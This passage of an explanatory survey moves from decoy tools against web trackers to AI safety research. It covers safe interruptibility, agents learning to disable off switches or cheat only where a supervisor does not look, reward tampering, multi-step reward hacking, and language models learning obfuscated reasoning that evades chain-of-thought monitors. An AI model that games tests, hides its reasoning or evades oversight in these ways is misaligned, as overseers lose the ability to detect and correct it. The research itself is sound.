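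These figures come from different versions of the tool and from small or old samples, so they don't give a current failure rate. *TrackMeNot* (2011), a later paper on the tool, describes the first versions as fairly simplistic and lacking strong privacy guarantees.

### A public tool supplies its own labels

Peddinti and Saxena's classifiers depended on labelled examples. The two researchers also tried methods that sort data without labels, but at default settings these put real searches and decoys in the same group. In a small test with three users, classifiers trained on a stranger's search history instead of the user's own found none of the real searches.

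A search engine can train a classifier to tell real searches from decoys because it can get examples of both. Its logs contain what the person searched for before installing the tool. It can collect decoys by running the tool on a computer that nobody uses, where every search is a decoy. Peddinti and Saxena did this for a week and collected 42,334 decoys. The classifier can learn patterns the decoys share even if nobody at the company has identified them. If the tool's developers change those patterns, the company can collect a new sample.

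Because search engines keep logs, the tracker can also apply a new method to old searches, even years later. Houssiau and colleagues point out that anyone who stored TrackMeNot users' searches can now go back and recover real ones. Users can update the tool, but they can't improve the decoys already in the logs.

There is little evidence that trackers filter out decoy data. Degeling and Herrmann found no sign in 2016 that Google did so, and the later test of AdNauseam suggests that many decoy clicks still got through. Howe and Nissenbaum's explanation is that filtering costs money, and a company that discards the data of people who use such tools loses profiles it could have sold. While few people use decoys, ignoring them may be the cheapest response. The separation rates therefore measure what a tracker could do if it tried. The clearest reaction on record is AdNauseam's ban from the Chrome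 store.

### HARPO: decoys chosen by learning

TrackMeNot picks its decoys without checking what effect they have. Zhang, Psounis and colleagues (2021), in *HARPO*, built a tool that uses RL to find the fake page visits that mislead a tracker most. Its reward has this form:

**reward for a fake visit = tracker's error after the visit − tracker's error before it − penalty for repeats**

The error can be the number of wrong interests in the profile or the rise in high bids from advertisers. The penalty stops HARPO from repeatedly visiting the same few effective pages, because that repetition would make it easy to spot.

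HARPO needs feedback from the tracker to learn. The data broker Oracle let people see the interests it had assigned to them, and advertisers' bids were often visible in the browser. The team created 10,000 artificial browsing histories, recorded the interests and bids each produced, and trained stand-in models to predict both. They then trained HARPO against these models, which respond far faster than a real tracker.

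The main test again used Oracle and ten real bidders, this time with 100 artificial users. About one page visit in ten was a decoy.

| Source of decoys | Share of assigned interests that were false | Average bid, relative to no decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Random ad links, in the style of AdNauseam | 13% | 1.21 times |
| Random pages from TrackThis, a Mozilla tool | 33% | 0.89 times |
| Random product pages | 33% | 1.69 times |
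| Product pages weighted by their average effect | 31% | 2.07 times |
| HARPO | 43% | 6.28 times |

Learning made the most difference to the bids. Random product pages made a third of the interests false, and HARPO raised that to 43%. HARPO also raised the average bid from $0.29 to $1.82 per thousand ad views, three times as high as the average under the next best method. The team aimed for higher bids because most bids are low and have more room to rise than fall. A high bid for an irrelevant ad means the advertiser has misjudged the user.

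The decoys mostly added false interests and removed few true ones. On average, HARPO changed 5.22 interests per profile, adding 3.89 and removing 1.33. Trackers use categories such as "health-dementia", and a user with that label could well keep it while gaining a few labels for things they have never cared about. The false labels make the profile less valuable to an advertiser but do little to protect someone who wants to hide one particular fact.

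The effect also carried over to models that HARPO had not trained on. When HARPO trained only on interests, it still roughly doubled the bids. With 100 real browsing histories from the AOL logs, it made 45% of the interests false.

### What happens when the tracker retrains

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a tracker could detect their tool, HARPO. They assumed the tracker could run HARPO and collect its output, and trained a classifier to judge whether a browsing history contained decoys. More decoys gave more privacy but made detection easier. At any level of privacy, HARPO was harder to detect than the other methods. Random product pages came fairly close, while the tested versions of AdNauseam and TrackThis were much easier to detect.

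The test covered only one round of adaptation. The detector trained on HARPO's decoys, but HARPO did not then train against the detector. The detector also judged whole histories, so the test doesn't show how well a tracker could identify and remove individual fake visits.

Zhang and colleagues recommend updating HARPO from time to time as trackers change, and its design allows this. But if both sides keep updating, the tracker has some advantages. HARPO's code is public, so a tracker can produce as many labelled decoys as it likes. HARPO has to wait for the tracker's reactions, and Oracle took about two days to show new interests. As with the spam filter, the side that updates more slowly gives the other time to adapt to it.

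A tracker can also hide the output that a user's tool learns from. HARPO learned from profiles and bids that were visible from outside. Degeling and Herrmann note that in July 2015 Google withdrew the page that showed people without an account the interests it had inferred about them, but kept profiling them. HARPO could still train on other trackers, though in tests the results carried over only partly.

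*SoK* (2025), a survey of research on web tracking, lists HARPO among the defences against behavioural profiling. The survey also covers tools that randomise a browser's technical details, such as how it draws graphics, so that trackers can't use them to recognise the device. Comparative studies have consistently found that these tools leave a detectable trace, and random output doesn't hide a user if only a few people's browsers produce it.

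Photo-cloaking tools make small changes to photos that are meant to mislead face recognition. They are in an even weaker position, because developers can keep training the recognition software after users have published their photos and can no longer update the cloaks.

### A game in which the tracker promises privacy

Trackers might do better by giving people less reason to use decoys. *A Stackelberg Game Perspective on the Conflict Between Machine Learning and Data Obfuscation* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2016) models this as a game between users and a company that trains a model on their data. The company first announces how much noise it will add to everyone's data before looking at it. Each user then decides how much more noise to add.

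The payoffs have the same three parts for both sides:

- **User:** value of an accurate model − own loss of privacy − cost of adding noise
- **Learner:** value of an accurate model − users' average loss of privacy − cost of adding noise

The learner benefits from users' privacy because privacy attracts customers. Accuracy falls with the square of the noise, while each user's privacy loss shrinks as the total noise on their data grows. Finding and installing a tool to add noise takes the same effort however much noise it produces.

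If the learner adds no noise, users tend to add a lot. Each user gets the full benefit of their own noise, but the loss of accuracy is spread over everybody. Pawlick and Zhu compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, since the users might all be better off if none of them added noise.

A small example with invented numbers shows how a promise can help. Let a user's privacy loss be 10 ÷ (1 + total noise), and suppose that a tool which adds 10 units of noise costs 1 to install. Independent noise combines like the sides of a right triangle, so 5 units from the learner and 10 from the user make about 11.2. The table gives the user's total loss, leaving out their small share of the damage to accuracy:

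| Learner's noise | User's loss without the tool | User's loss with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 0.8 + 1 = 1.8 |

Without a promise, the user installs the tool and the data carries 10 units of noise. If the learner promises to add 5 units itself, the tool is no longer worth the trouble to the user, and the data carries only those 5. Because the damage grows with the square of the noise, halving the noise cuts the damage to a quarter. The learner benefits if this gain outweighs the combined burden of adding the noise and slightly weakening its users' privacy.

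The learner only has to offer users enough privacy that the extra protection from a tool isn't worth the effort of installing it. In Pawlick and Zhu's numerical results, users added as much noise as the calculation allowed at the four lower levels of learner noise, and none at the highest. Users who cared more about privacy needed the learner to promise more noise.

The model suggests that a company has less to gain from small promises if browsers come with decoy tools already installed, because using them no longer takes the effort that deters users. It assumes that the learner keeps its promises and that users believe them. The results are calculated for users with identical preferences, so they show why a promise could benefit a company but not how often it would.

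### Noise that works when everyone knows the method

TrackMeNot protects users less as the tracker learns more about how the tool works. Houssiau and colleagues therefore studied decoy tools under the assumption that the tracker knows everything about the method, including how the tool picks decoys. The tracker also knows the user's habits and has unlimited computing power. In their model, the tool sends a fixed number of searches at once, one of them real.

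Under these conditions, they require three things of a decoy tool. The tracker should find it hard to tell which search is real. It should also find it hard to tell what that search is about, which rules out decoys that merely misspell it. And if the tracker learns the topic some other way, it should still be unable to pick out the real search.

Houssiau and colleagues proved that there is a trade-off between hiding a search's topic and hiding the search itself from someone who already knows the topic. Suppose a tool sends 12 equally plausible searches. If each is on a different topic, anyone who learns the topic can identify the real search. If all 12 are on one topic, they reveal the topic. Four searches on each of three topics provide some of both protections.

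Even a perfect tool of this kind reveals that the user searched for one of the 12 things, because it has to send the real search to get the results. Stronger guarantees are possible if the real data sometimes stays hidden. Differential privacy, a framework that the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork developed, limits how much one person's data can affect the outcome of a calculation. In the definition that Pawlick and Zhu use, for any two databases that differ in one person's entry and any set of possible results:

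**P(result from one database) ≤ e^ε × P(result from the other) + δ**

The number e is about 2.718. A small ε (epsilon) means the result would be almost as likely whatever the person's entry contained, so the result reveals little about them. δ (delta) is the small amount by which the probability may exceed the limit set by ε.

Randomized response, a survey technique, applies the same idea to a single answer. Suppose a survey asks a sensitive yes-or-no question, and each person's device gives the true answer with probability 3/4 and the false one with probability 1/4. A "yes" is then three times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no. This satisfies the definition with e^ε = 3 (ε ≈ 1.1) and δ = 0.

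Suppose that 100 people in a group of 1,000 have the trait, so an observer starts with a 10% suspicion of each person. On average, 75 of those 100 will say yes, and 225 of the other 900 will falsely say yes. That makes 300 yeses, 75 of them true, so a "yes" raises the suspicion from 10% to 25%. A "no" lowers it to about 3.6%.

The survey can still estimate the true share for the group. If a share *y* of people say yes, the best estimate is (*y* − 0.25) ÷ 0.5. Here *y* is 0.30, which gives the correct 10%. With 10,000 respondents, the estimate would usually be within about two percentage points of the true share.

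The calculation already assumes that the observer knows the method, including the 3/4, so publishing it doesn't weaken the protection. The protection comes from a random draw that the observer can't see, which is also why random checks can work after an overseer has announced them. A tracker could collect labelled examples by running the software on a thousand of its own machines and still be unable to tell whether a particular "yes" was true.

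However, the protection weakens with each repeated answer. If the survey asks the same people again and their devices make a fresh draw, about 56 of the 75 people who truthfully said yes the first time will say it again, as will about 56 of the 225 who said it falsely. After two independent yeses, the chance that a person's true answer is yes is therefore 50%. A third yes raises it to 75% and a fourth to 90%. Each answer adds 1.1 to the total ε, and the same sort of accounting limits how often developers can safely consult a test set.

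A device can avoid this by making one draw and giving the same answer every time, since a repeated "yes" then contains no new information. That works as long as the question stays the same, but a tracker watches thousands of different searches and page visits, many of which reflect the same few interests. If the device draws separately for each of them, it needs far more noise per visit to keep those interests private, which makes the data less useful to everyone.

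## Interruptions and approvals in reinforcement learning

People who use decoy tools can't change how a tracker learns, but the developers of an RL agent choose its learning method. They can therefore look for one that gives the agent no reason to avoid corrections.

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside or carry boxes in from outside. Carrying is more important, so it earns a larger reward. But it rains half the time, and then a supervisor has to shut the robot down and bring it inside. The robot earns nothing on those trips, so it may learn to stay indoors, although nobody meant to discourage the outdoor work. In other settings, the same kind of learning could lead an agent to disable its off switch.

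Suppose that carrying outdoors earns a reward of 10, sorting indoors earns 6, and an interrupted trip earns 0. If half the trips outdoors are interrupted, an agent that averages the rewards it received values carrying at 5 and switches to sorting. An agent that estimates what its own choices would have earned without the interruptions values carrying at 10, so the interruptions don't change its preference.

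### Q-learning and Sarsa

Two standard RL algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, behave in these two ways. Both keep a table of estimates, in which Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent expects if it takes action a in situation s and then carries on. After every action, the agent adjusts one entry:

**Q-learning: new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]**

**Sarsa: new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × Q(s′, next action)]**

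Here r is the reward received and s′ is the situation that follows. The learning rate α determines how far one experience moves the estimate, and γ determines how much later rewards count. The rules differ only in the last term. Q-learning uses the highest estimate among all the actions a′ possible in the new situation. Sarsa uses the estimate for the action the agent actually takes next, even if a supervisor forced it.

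To apply this to the robot, let γ be 1 and let stepping outside earn nothing in itself. Once outside, the robot either carries a box or shuts down, and in the rain the supervisor forces it to shut down. Both algorithms learn that carrying is worth 10 and shutting down 0. They disagree about the decision to step outside, which comes one action earlier:

| Algorithm | Value of going outside | Value of sorting | Choice |
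|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | the larger of 10 and 0 = 10 | 6 | Outside |
| Sarsa | ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 | 6 | Inside |

Q-learning ignores the stops only if the robot records them as changes to its own action, so the entry after a stop has to be "shut down, earned 0". If the robot recorded "tried to carry a box, earned 0", Q-learning would average the zeros into the value of carrying and arrive at 5, and the robot would stay inside as well. Orseau and Armstrong therefore treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's behaviour, not as an event in the outside world.

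They also found a simple repair for Sarsa, called Safe Sarsa. Its last term is the estimate for an action freshly drawn from the agent's own policy. On a rainy trip, that action would usually be carrying a box, which is what the robot would have done without the supervisor.

Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted trips from the training data is likely to introduce a bias of its own. For example, if the supervisor mostly stopped trips that were going badly, the remaining data would make the outdoor work look better than it is.

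### What the theorem guarantees

Orseau and Armstrong define an agent as safely interruptible if it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. This must hold for any rule about when to interrupt and for any behaviour the interruption imposes, such as stopping or backing away from a cliff. Interruptions may bias the agent as long as the bias disappears in the long run.

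Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa meet the definition and that standard Sarsa does not. The proof assumes a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and rewards that stay within fixed limits. The learning rate has to shrink, but slowly enough for the agent to keep learning. The agent also has to keep trying every action in every situation indefinitely, while acting at random less and less often.

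That last assumption means that the stop button has to fail sometimes, though less and less often, because if it always worked, the agent might never learn what follows the actions that the supervisor prevents. In one schedule that the proof allows, the chance of failure is 1 divided by the natural logarithm of the number of steps so far, which is about 14% after a thousand steps and 7% after a million. In another, it is 1 divided by the square root of the number of visits to a situation, which is 1% after 10,000 visits. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the button could become reliable faster. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which extends the idea to several agents, also rules out constant interruption during learning.

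A second theorem concerns an idealized agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. With small changes, it is also safely interruptible, in the weaker sense that its average shortfall from the best behaviour goes to zero. No computer could run this agent, but it is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent reward-seeker must resist being switched off.

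The drawback of safe interruptibility is that the agent doesn't learn from being stopped whether to go outside. The Q-learning robot keeps going out in the rain, where it receives an average reward of 5 per trip when it could receive 6 indoors, and it needs a supervisor for as long as it works. Orseau and Armstrong can accept this because they assume that the designer has already specified the right reward and that the stops aren't meant to teach the agent anything. If the reward is flawed, stopping the agent prevents the damage each time but doesn't correct what it is trying to do.

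### Agents that ignore overrides and agents that adapt

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended the analysis to other algorithms and other kinds of intervention. RL researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible situations and actions, the probabilities of what follows each action, and the rewards. Langlois and Everitt add a function that gives the probability of each action being carried out, given the situation and the agent's policy, and call the result a modified-action Markov decision process. Because the function depends on the whole policy, it can represent a supervisor who checks how the agent would behave in other situations before letting it act.

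An agent might respond to such a supervisor in two ways. It might move towards situations with less oversight, for instance by hiding or by disabling an off switch. Or it might change its policy so that the supervisor has less reason to step in at the moment.

Langlois and Everitt compared four algorithms:

- **Q-learning** ignores the overrides, as before.
- **Virtual Sarsa** uses the same update as Safe Sarsa and also ignores them.
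- **Empirical Sarsa** is standard Sarsa. It takes future overrides into account but not an override of its current action, so it has reason to seek out situations with less oversight but not to disguise its policy.
- **Evolution strategies** try out many variants of a policy and favour those that earn the most in total. They have reason to do both, because they go only by the final score.

One experiment gave each agent a choice between doing a task in a simulation and doing it for real. In the simulation, completing the task honestly earned a reward of 0 and exploiting a flaw in the scoring earned 1. In the real task, honest work earned 2 and the exploit earned 3. Whenever an agent entered the real task, a supervisor simulated its policy. If the simulated agent used the exploit, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent received a penalty of 3.

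| Algorithm | Task it chose | In the simulation | In the real task | Reward for its chosen task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −3 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Works honestly | Exploits | 3 |

Each algorithm produced the same policy in all 100 of its training runs, and none produced the honest policy, which would have earned a reward of 2. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa never changed their behavior, even though the supervisor caught them repeatedly. Empirical Sarsa learned to avoid the task with the supervisor. Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which was to cheat only where the supervisor didn't look.

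Langlois and Everitt say the two algorithms with the worst scores are arguably preferable, because their failures make the flaw in the reward obvious. This is a good argument if someone reads the supervisor's log and then fixes the reward. Otherwise, the agent earns −3 indefinitely.

They also tested the algorithms on two small grid worlds from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). In the first, a supervisor could freeze the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent had disabled the off switch. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa generally left the switch alone, although individual runs of Virtual Sarsa wavered. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled it.

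In the second, a bottle of whisky stood on the agent's path. Drinking it earned a small reward but made many of the agent's later moves random, so the agent took longer to reach the goal. The results were reversed. The other two algorithms avoided the whisky, but Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank it, because an algorithm that ignores interference with its future actions also ignores damage to itself.

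A designer can sometimes handle both the bottle and the off switch correctly by choosing what the agent records. If the log contains the moves that a drunk agent intended, Q-learning treats their random results as part of the world and learns to avoid the bottle. The off switch can still count as an override. This doesn't work when a supervisor inspects the whole policy, because the interference then depends on more than the agent's move in the current situation.

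Whether an algorithm adapts to overrides depends on whether its estimates of the future include them. *AI Safety Gridworlds* had explained the difference between algorithms by whether they learn on-policy or off-policy. On-policy algorithms such as Sarsa learn the value of the behaviour they are following, while off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning can learn the best behaviour while following another. This division doesn't predict which algorithms adapt, because Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and ignores overrides.

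Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether methods that search for a policy directly could easily be made safely interruptible. This gap is significant because developers often train language models with one such method, policy gradients, which makes well-rewarded actions more likely.

### Asking about an action the agent did not take

Safe interruptibility protects the stop button but assumes that the reward is accurate. An agent may also be able to change the feedback it learns from, for example by persuading a user to give higher ratings. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) calls this tampering and proposes a way to remove the incentive for it without having to detect it.

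When an agent learns from approval, a supervisor scores an action by how good it is overall, including its later consequences, and the agent tries to choose the action with the highest score. Usually, the supervisor scores the action the agent has just taken. If that action tampers with the score, the agent receives inflated feedback about tampering and does more of it.

Decoupled approval breaks this link by drawing two actions independently from the agent's policy. The agent carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only from the answer. Tampering can still inflate a score, but the score is usually for an action other than the one that did the tampering.

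Suppose that doing the task deserves a score of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score comes next. The agent currently tampers 20% of the time, so under decoupled approval every question gets an average of 2 extra points:

| Action | True approval | Score if the supervisor rates the action taken | Average score under decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the task | 1 | 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
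| Tamper | 0 | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 2 = 2 |

In the usual arrangement, tampering appears to score 9 points higher than doing the task. With decoupling, doing the task scores 1 point higher, as it does in the true scores. Uesato and colleagues proved that decoupling makes the average policy-gradient update the same as it would be without tampering. Their Q-learning version also converges to the actions the supervisor prefers, provided it corrects for some actions being queried more often than others.

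Both proofs require that tampering add the same amount whichever action the question concerns. They also assume that the supervisor's approval is accurate.

The researchers tested the method in a 3D world where agents collected apples. The distance between two blocks represented the feedback, so an agent could change its score by moving them. An episode counted as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

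| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard RL with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard RL with feedback that agents couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

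The agent in the last row gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% was presumably accidental. Decoupled approval with policy gradients reduced tampering to the same level.

Most of the improvement over standard RL came from switching to approval and having the agent consider only the score for its next action. Agents trained this way tampered when they came across the blocks but didn't go looking for them. Adding decoupling removed much of this opportunistic tampering.

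The detector was a neural network trained on labelled examples, and the agent was penalized during training whenever the detector flagged tampering. The detector caught every episode with tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. The agent that did train against it ended up tampering undetected in 46% of its episodes. The rise from 78% to 84% means little, since results for standard RL varied by about 20 points between runs, but there is no sign that the penalty helped.

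These results depend on a very good supervisor. The approval scores came from a network that had learned the same task with secure rewards, whereas a human would have to judge actions that nobody carried out. Uesato and colleagues also concede that their assumption about tampering is too strong for many real settings. Some actions specifically raise approval of themselves. If a chatbot convinces its user that flattery is helpful, the user will rate flattery more highly when asked about it later, and decoupling doesn't cancel that out.

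### MONA: rewarding foresight

Decoupled approval changes which action the supervisor judges. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", instead changes how far ahead the agent is trained to optimize. It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs at least two steps to get an undeserved reward, such as disabling a sensor and then exploiting its absence.

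Ordinary RL encourages the first step because a later reward makes it pay off. MONA removes that connection:

**Ordinary RL: value of a step = its immediate reward + the later rewards it leads to**

**MONA: value of a step = its immediate reward + the overseer's forecast of its usefulness**

The overseer forecasts the value of each step without seeing what it leads to. An agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer. If the overseer sees no point in disabling a sensor, the agent gains nothing from disabling it, even if the overseer would not have recognized the hack that followed.

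Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary RL in three environments. The first two used Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. Both methods received the same rewards for each step and differed only in whether rewards for the second step also affected the first.

In one MONA experiment, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. Models trained with ordinary RL wrote tests that were correct but too simple, then wrote programs that passed them without solving the problem. These models earned a high reward but did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The MONA models earned less reward in training but did better on the thorough tests. The prompt told the model to be a bad programmer, which left room for improvement but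 made the set-up less realistic.

**Loan applications.** The model summarized an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Models trained with ordinary RL scored higher than was possible without using nationality, yet the average monitor penalty stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, these models' performance fell sharply. The MONA models scored about as well as possible without nationality, and changing it did not affect their performance.

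In Camera Dropbox, a small grid world, an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. An agent trained with ordinary RL learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole for two points. An agent trained with MONA learned to push in a single box.

The loan experiment shows that ordinary RL can reward hidden information when a later step can use it, and that MONA can prevent this. It doesn't show that penalizing mentions of nationality taught the model to hide its reasoning, because in one run the researchers accidentally rewarded those mentions instead and the results were much the same. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began.

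### What counts as foresight

MONA depends on keeping real outcomes out of the approval. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task by replacing the overseer's forecast. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the decision-maker and used the reward for the copy's decision as the approval. The model then learned to write summaries that passed nationality on to the copy, and the reward hacking returned.

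Outcomes can also influence approval through an expert forecaster. Suppose the overseer uses a prediction market to forecast how well a loan summary will do. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it was likely to succeed.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the ideal overseer with one that had learned from examples. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely an action was to belong to intended behaviour or to a hack, and the difference between the estimates served as the approval. In the original results for neural-network agents, which Heath checked from the published data, reward hacking occurred in 91.5% of episodes under ordinary RL and in none under MONA.

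| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with an ideal overseer | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

The 0% in the last row is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that rarely manages to push a box anywhere has little chance to cheat. The agent trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath ran most settings only once. With longer training, the agent might learn the task or learn to exploit the classifiers' mistakes.

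Farquhar and colleagues found that imperfect forecasts can be enough. They added random noise to the ideal overseer's forecasts in Camera Dropbox and let the agent plan several steps ahead to compensate. Even with a lot of noise, the agent performed well without hacking at some planning distances, but it hacked again when it planned too far ahead. Random noise is a mild test, though, because it leaves no consistent mistake for an agent to exploit, whereas a learned overseer is more likely to make the same mistake every time.

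### The cost, and an overseer who is fooled

An agent trained with MONA won't learn a good strategy that its overseer can't recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the Go program AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in their second game looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have given the move a low score, so an agent trained with MONA would have had trouble finding it. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they considered limited and mostly detectable.

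In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) still describe MONA as removing the incentive for multi-step hacks that an overseer couldn't detect. They present it as an alternative to their team's main oversight work, which is aimed at improving the overseer's judgment, mostly through research on debates between AI systems.

MONA also offers no protection against hacks that take a single step. The programming model could have written code that recognized the expected tests and returned stored answers, without any preparation in the first step. Flattering a user in one chatbot reply is another example. Developers can divide the work into smaller steps that are easier to judge, but a very capable system might do serious harm even in a short step.

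Farquhar and colleagues proved that under MONA an agent has no incentive to influence later rewards. But the overseer's current approval is itself a reward, so the agent still has an incentive to make a bad step look good. Letting the agent explain its plan first may help an honest overseer understand the plan, but it also gives the agent another opportunity to mislead. The theorem covers only the incentives that this training creates, so a model that had acquired a goal elsewhere could still pursue it over many steps.

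For the systems of the time, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to improve their monitoring before turning to MONA. They also warned against using a weak monitor as a training signal, which they compared to breeding resistant bacteria by treating an infection with a weak antibiotic.

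## Monitors that read a model's reasoning during training

In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported an experiment on the danger Farquhar and colleagues had warned about, that of making a weak monitor's verdicts part of the reward. Their monitor read the model's chain of thought, the text in which a language model reasons through a problem and may plan its next steps before answering. RL usually scores only the final result, so a model can write a plan to cheat without losing reward. A monitor that reads the plan can flag the cheating even if the finished work looks fine.

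*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives two reasons why such plans tend to show up in the text. First, on hard tasks, the model has to write out its reasoning. A transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, passes each piece of text through a fixed number of layers. Later layers' results can return to earlier layers only as written text, so a long enough series of dependent steps has to go through the chain of thought. Second, models often write out their reasoning even on easier tasks, though training can change this tendency.

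A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can still fail. The model could leave the incriminating part out of the text, and some harmful actions take little reasoning.

Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning or actions. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured it in 24 test environments. In almost all of them, monitors that read the reasoning did much better than those that saw only actions and final outputs, and models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. But results varied by subject, and monitorability was very low in one test of reasoning about sycophancy.

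### Two cheats in a training run

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) first used a monitor only to watch OpenAI's most advanced model of the time as it trained on coding tasks. The model had to edit a set of code files until every unit test (a short program that checks one part of the code) passed. The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model, with a simple instruction to look for cheating on the tests.

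During training, the model discovered two cheats that worked in nearly every environment. One ended the run before all the tests had finished, and the other made the tests skip themselves. Once the researchers knew about them, they could find every instance with a plain text search and count how many the monitor had caught:

| What the monitor read | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both cheats together |
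|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Actions, outputs and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% |

The monitor missed 5% of these cheats when it could read the reasoning and 40% when it saw only actions. Reading the reasoning made its flags only slightly less precise, with 77% of them for one of the two cheats instead of 81%. Some of the remaining flags were for other kinds of cheating.

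The reasoning helps because code alone often doesn't reveal the model's motive. A function that always reports success could be a placeholder, a mistake or a cheat. In one case from the training run, the reasoning showed that the model had noticed the tests checked only one function, judged a real solution to be hard, and decided to get around the tests.

During training, the monitor flagged the second cheat before the staff noticed it, and the team then repaired the flaw in the environments. But the 95% figure applies to two crude, very common cheats that people eventually found. Baker and colleagues concede that other cheats may have escaped both the monitor and the staff, although they had come across few examples.

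### Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward

Baker and colleagues next trained a less advanced model on the same kind of task. They made cheating easy to do and measure by letting the model edit the tests, although the prompt prohibited this. A solution counted as cheating if it passed every test but failed at least one once the researchers undid the edits. This time the monitor read only the model's reasoning, not its actions, so the team could isolate the effect on that text.

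When only the tests determined the reward, the model cheated more and more as training went on. It cheated openly in its reasoning, and by the middle of training the monitor caught nearly every case.

The team then trained another copy that earned a reward only if all the tests passed and the monitor raised no flag. This copy wrote more genuine solutions throughout training and cheated less overall. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the share of its cheating that the monitor caught fell to nearly zero. It had learned obfuscated reasoning, which means misbehaving while writing reasoning that looks harmless to a monitor.

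The way reward was assigned helps explain why cheating survived. A cheat that the monitor flagged received no reward, but neither did an honest attempt that failed. In a hypothetical case, a model's honest attempts at a hard problem succeed only 5% of the time, and the monitor catches 90% of its cheats. Cheating still earns twice as much reward on average as honest work, because 10% of cheats escape the monitor.

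A developer could instead keep the monitor out of training and use it afterwards to reject flagged solutions. Baker and colleagues compared the two approaches by giving each model up to 32 attempts at a problem and keeping the first solution the monitor accepted. Early in training, the model trained against the monitor delivered more genuine solutions than the ordinary model and no more cheats. But about a quarter of the way through training, the cheats among its accepted solutions began to rise quickly, while the ordinary model's stayed low.

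By the middle of training, the ordinary model often failed to produce a single acceptable solution in 32 attempts. Such a failure is useless to a customer, but the developer can see from it that something has gone wrong. The other model could always produce a solution that the monitor accepted, so its developer would not have had this warning.

Stopping early would have kept the benefit and avoided most of the harm. But Baker and colleagues could see the turning point only because they had a separate measure of cheating, which developers lack in most real environments. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) therefore advised developers against putting strong pressure on the chain of thought, and urged extreme caution even with light pressure. It suggested that if users want to see the reasoning, a separate model can write a summary fit to show them.

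The experiment made it unusually easy for the model to hide its cheating, because editing a test takes so little planning that the model could do it without writing a plan. A monitor that also read the model's actions would have had a good chance of spotting the edit. Baker and colleagues expect more complicated cheats to be harder to carry out without revealing them in written reasoning, but they expect this protection to weaken as models become able to do more without it.

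### What a low score leaves open

OpenAI ran these experiments on private models and systems. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, reproduced the effect on open models in two environments. One used basic programming problems that a model could solve honestly. In the other, called Largest Island, cheating was the only way to earn the reward. Obfuscated reasoning appeared in both, so it can occur even when a model could solve the task honestly.

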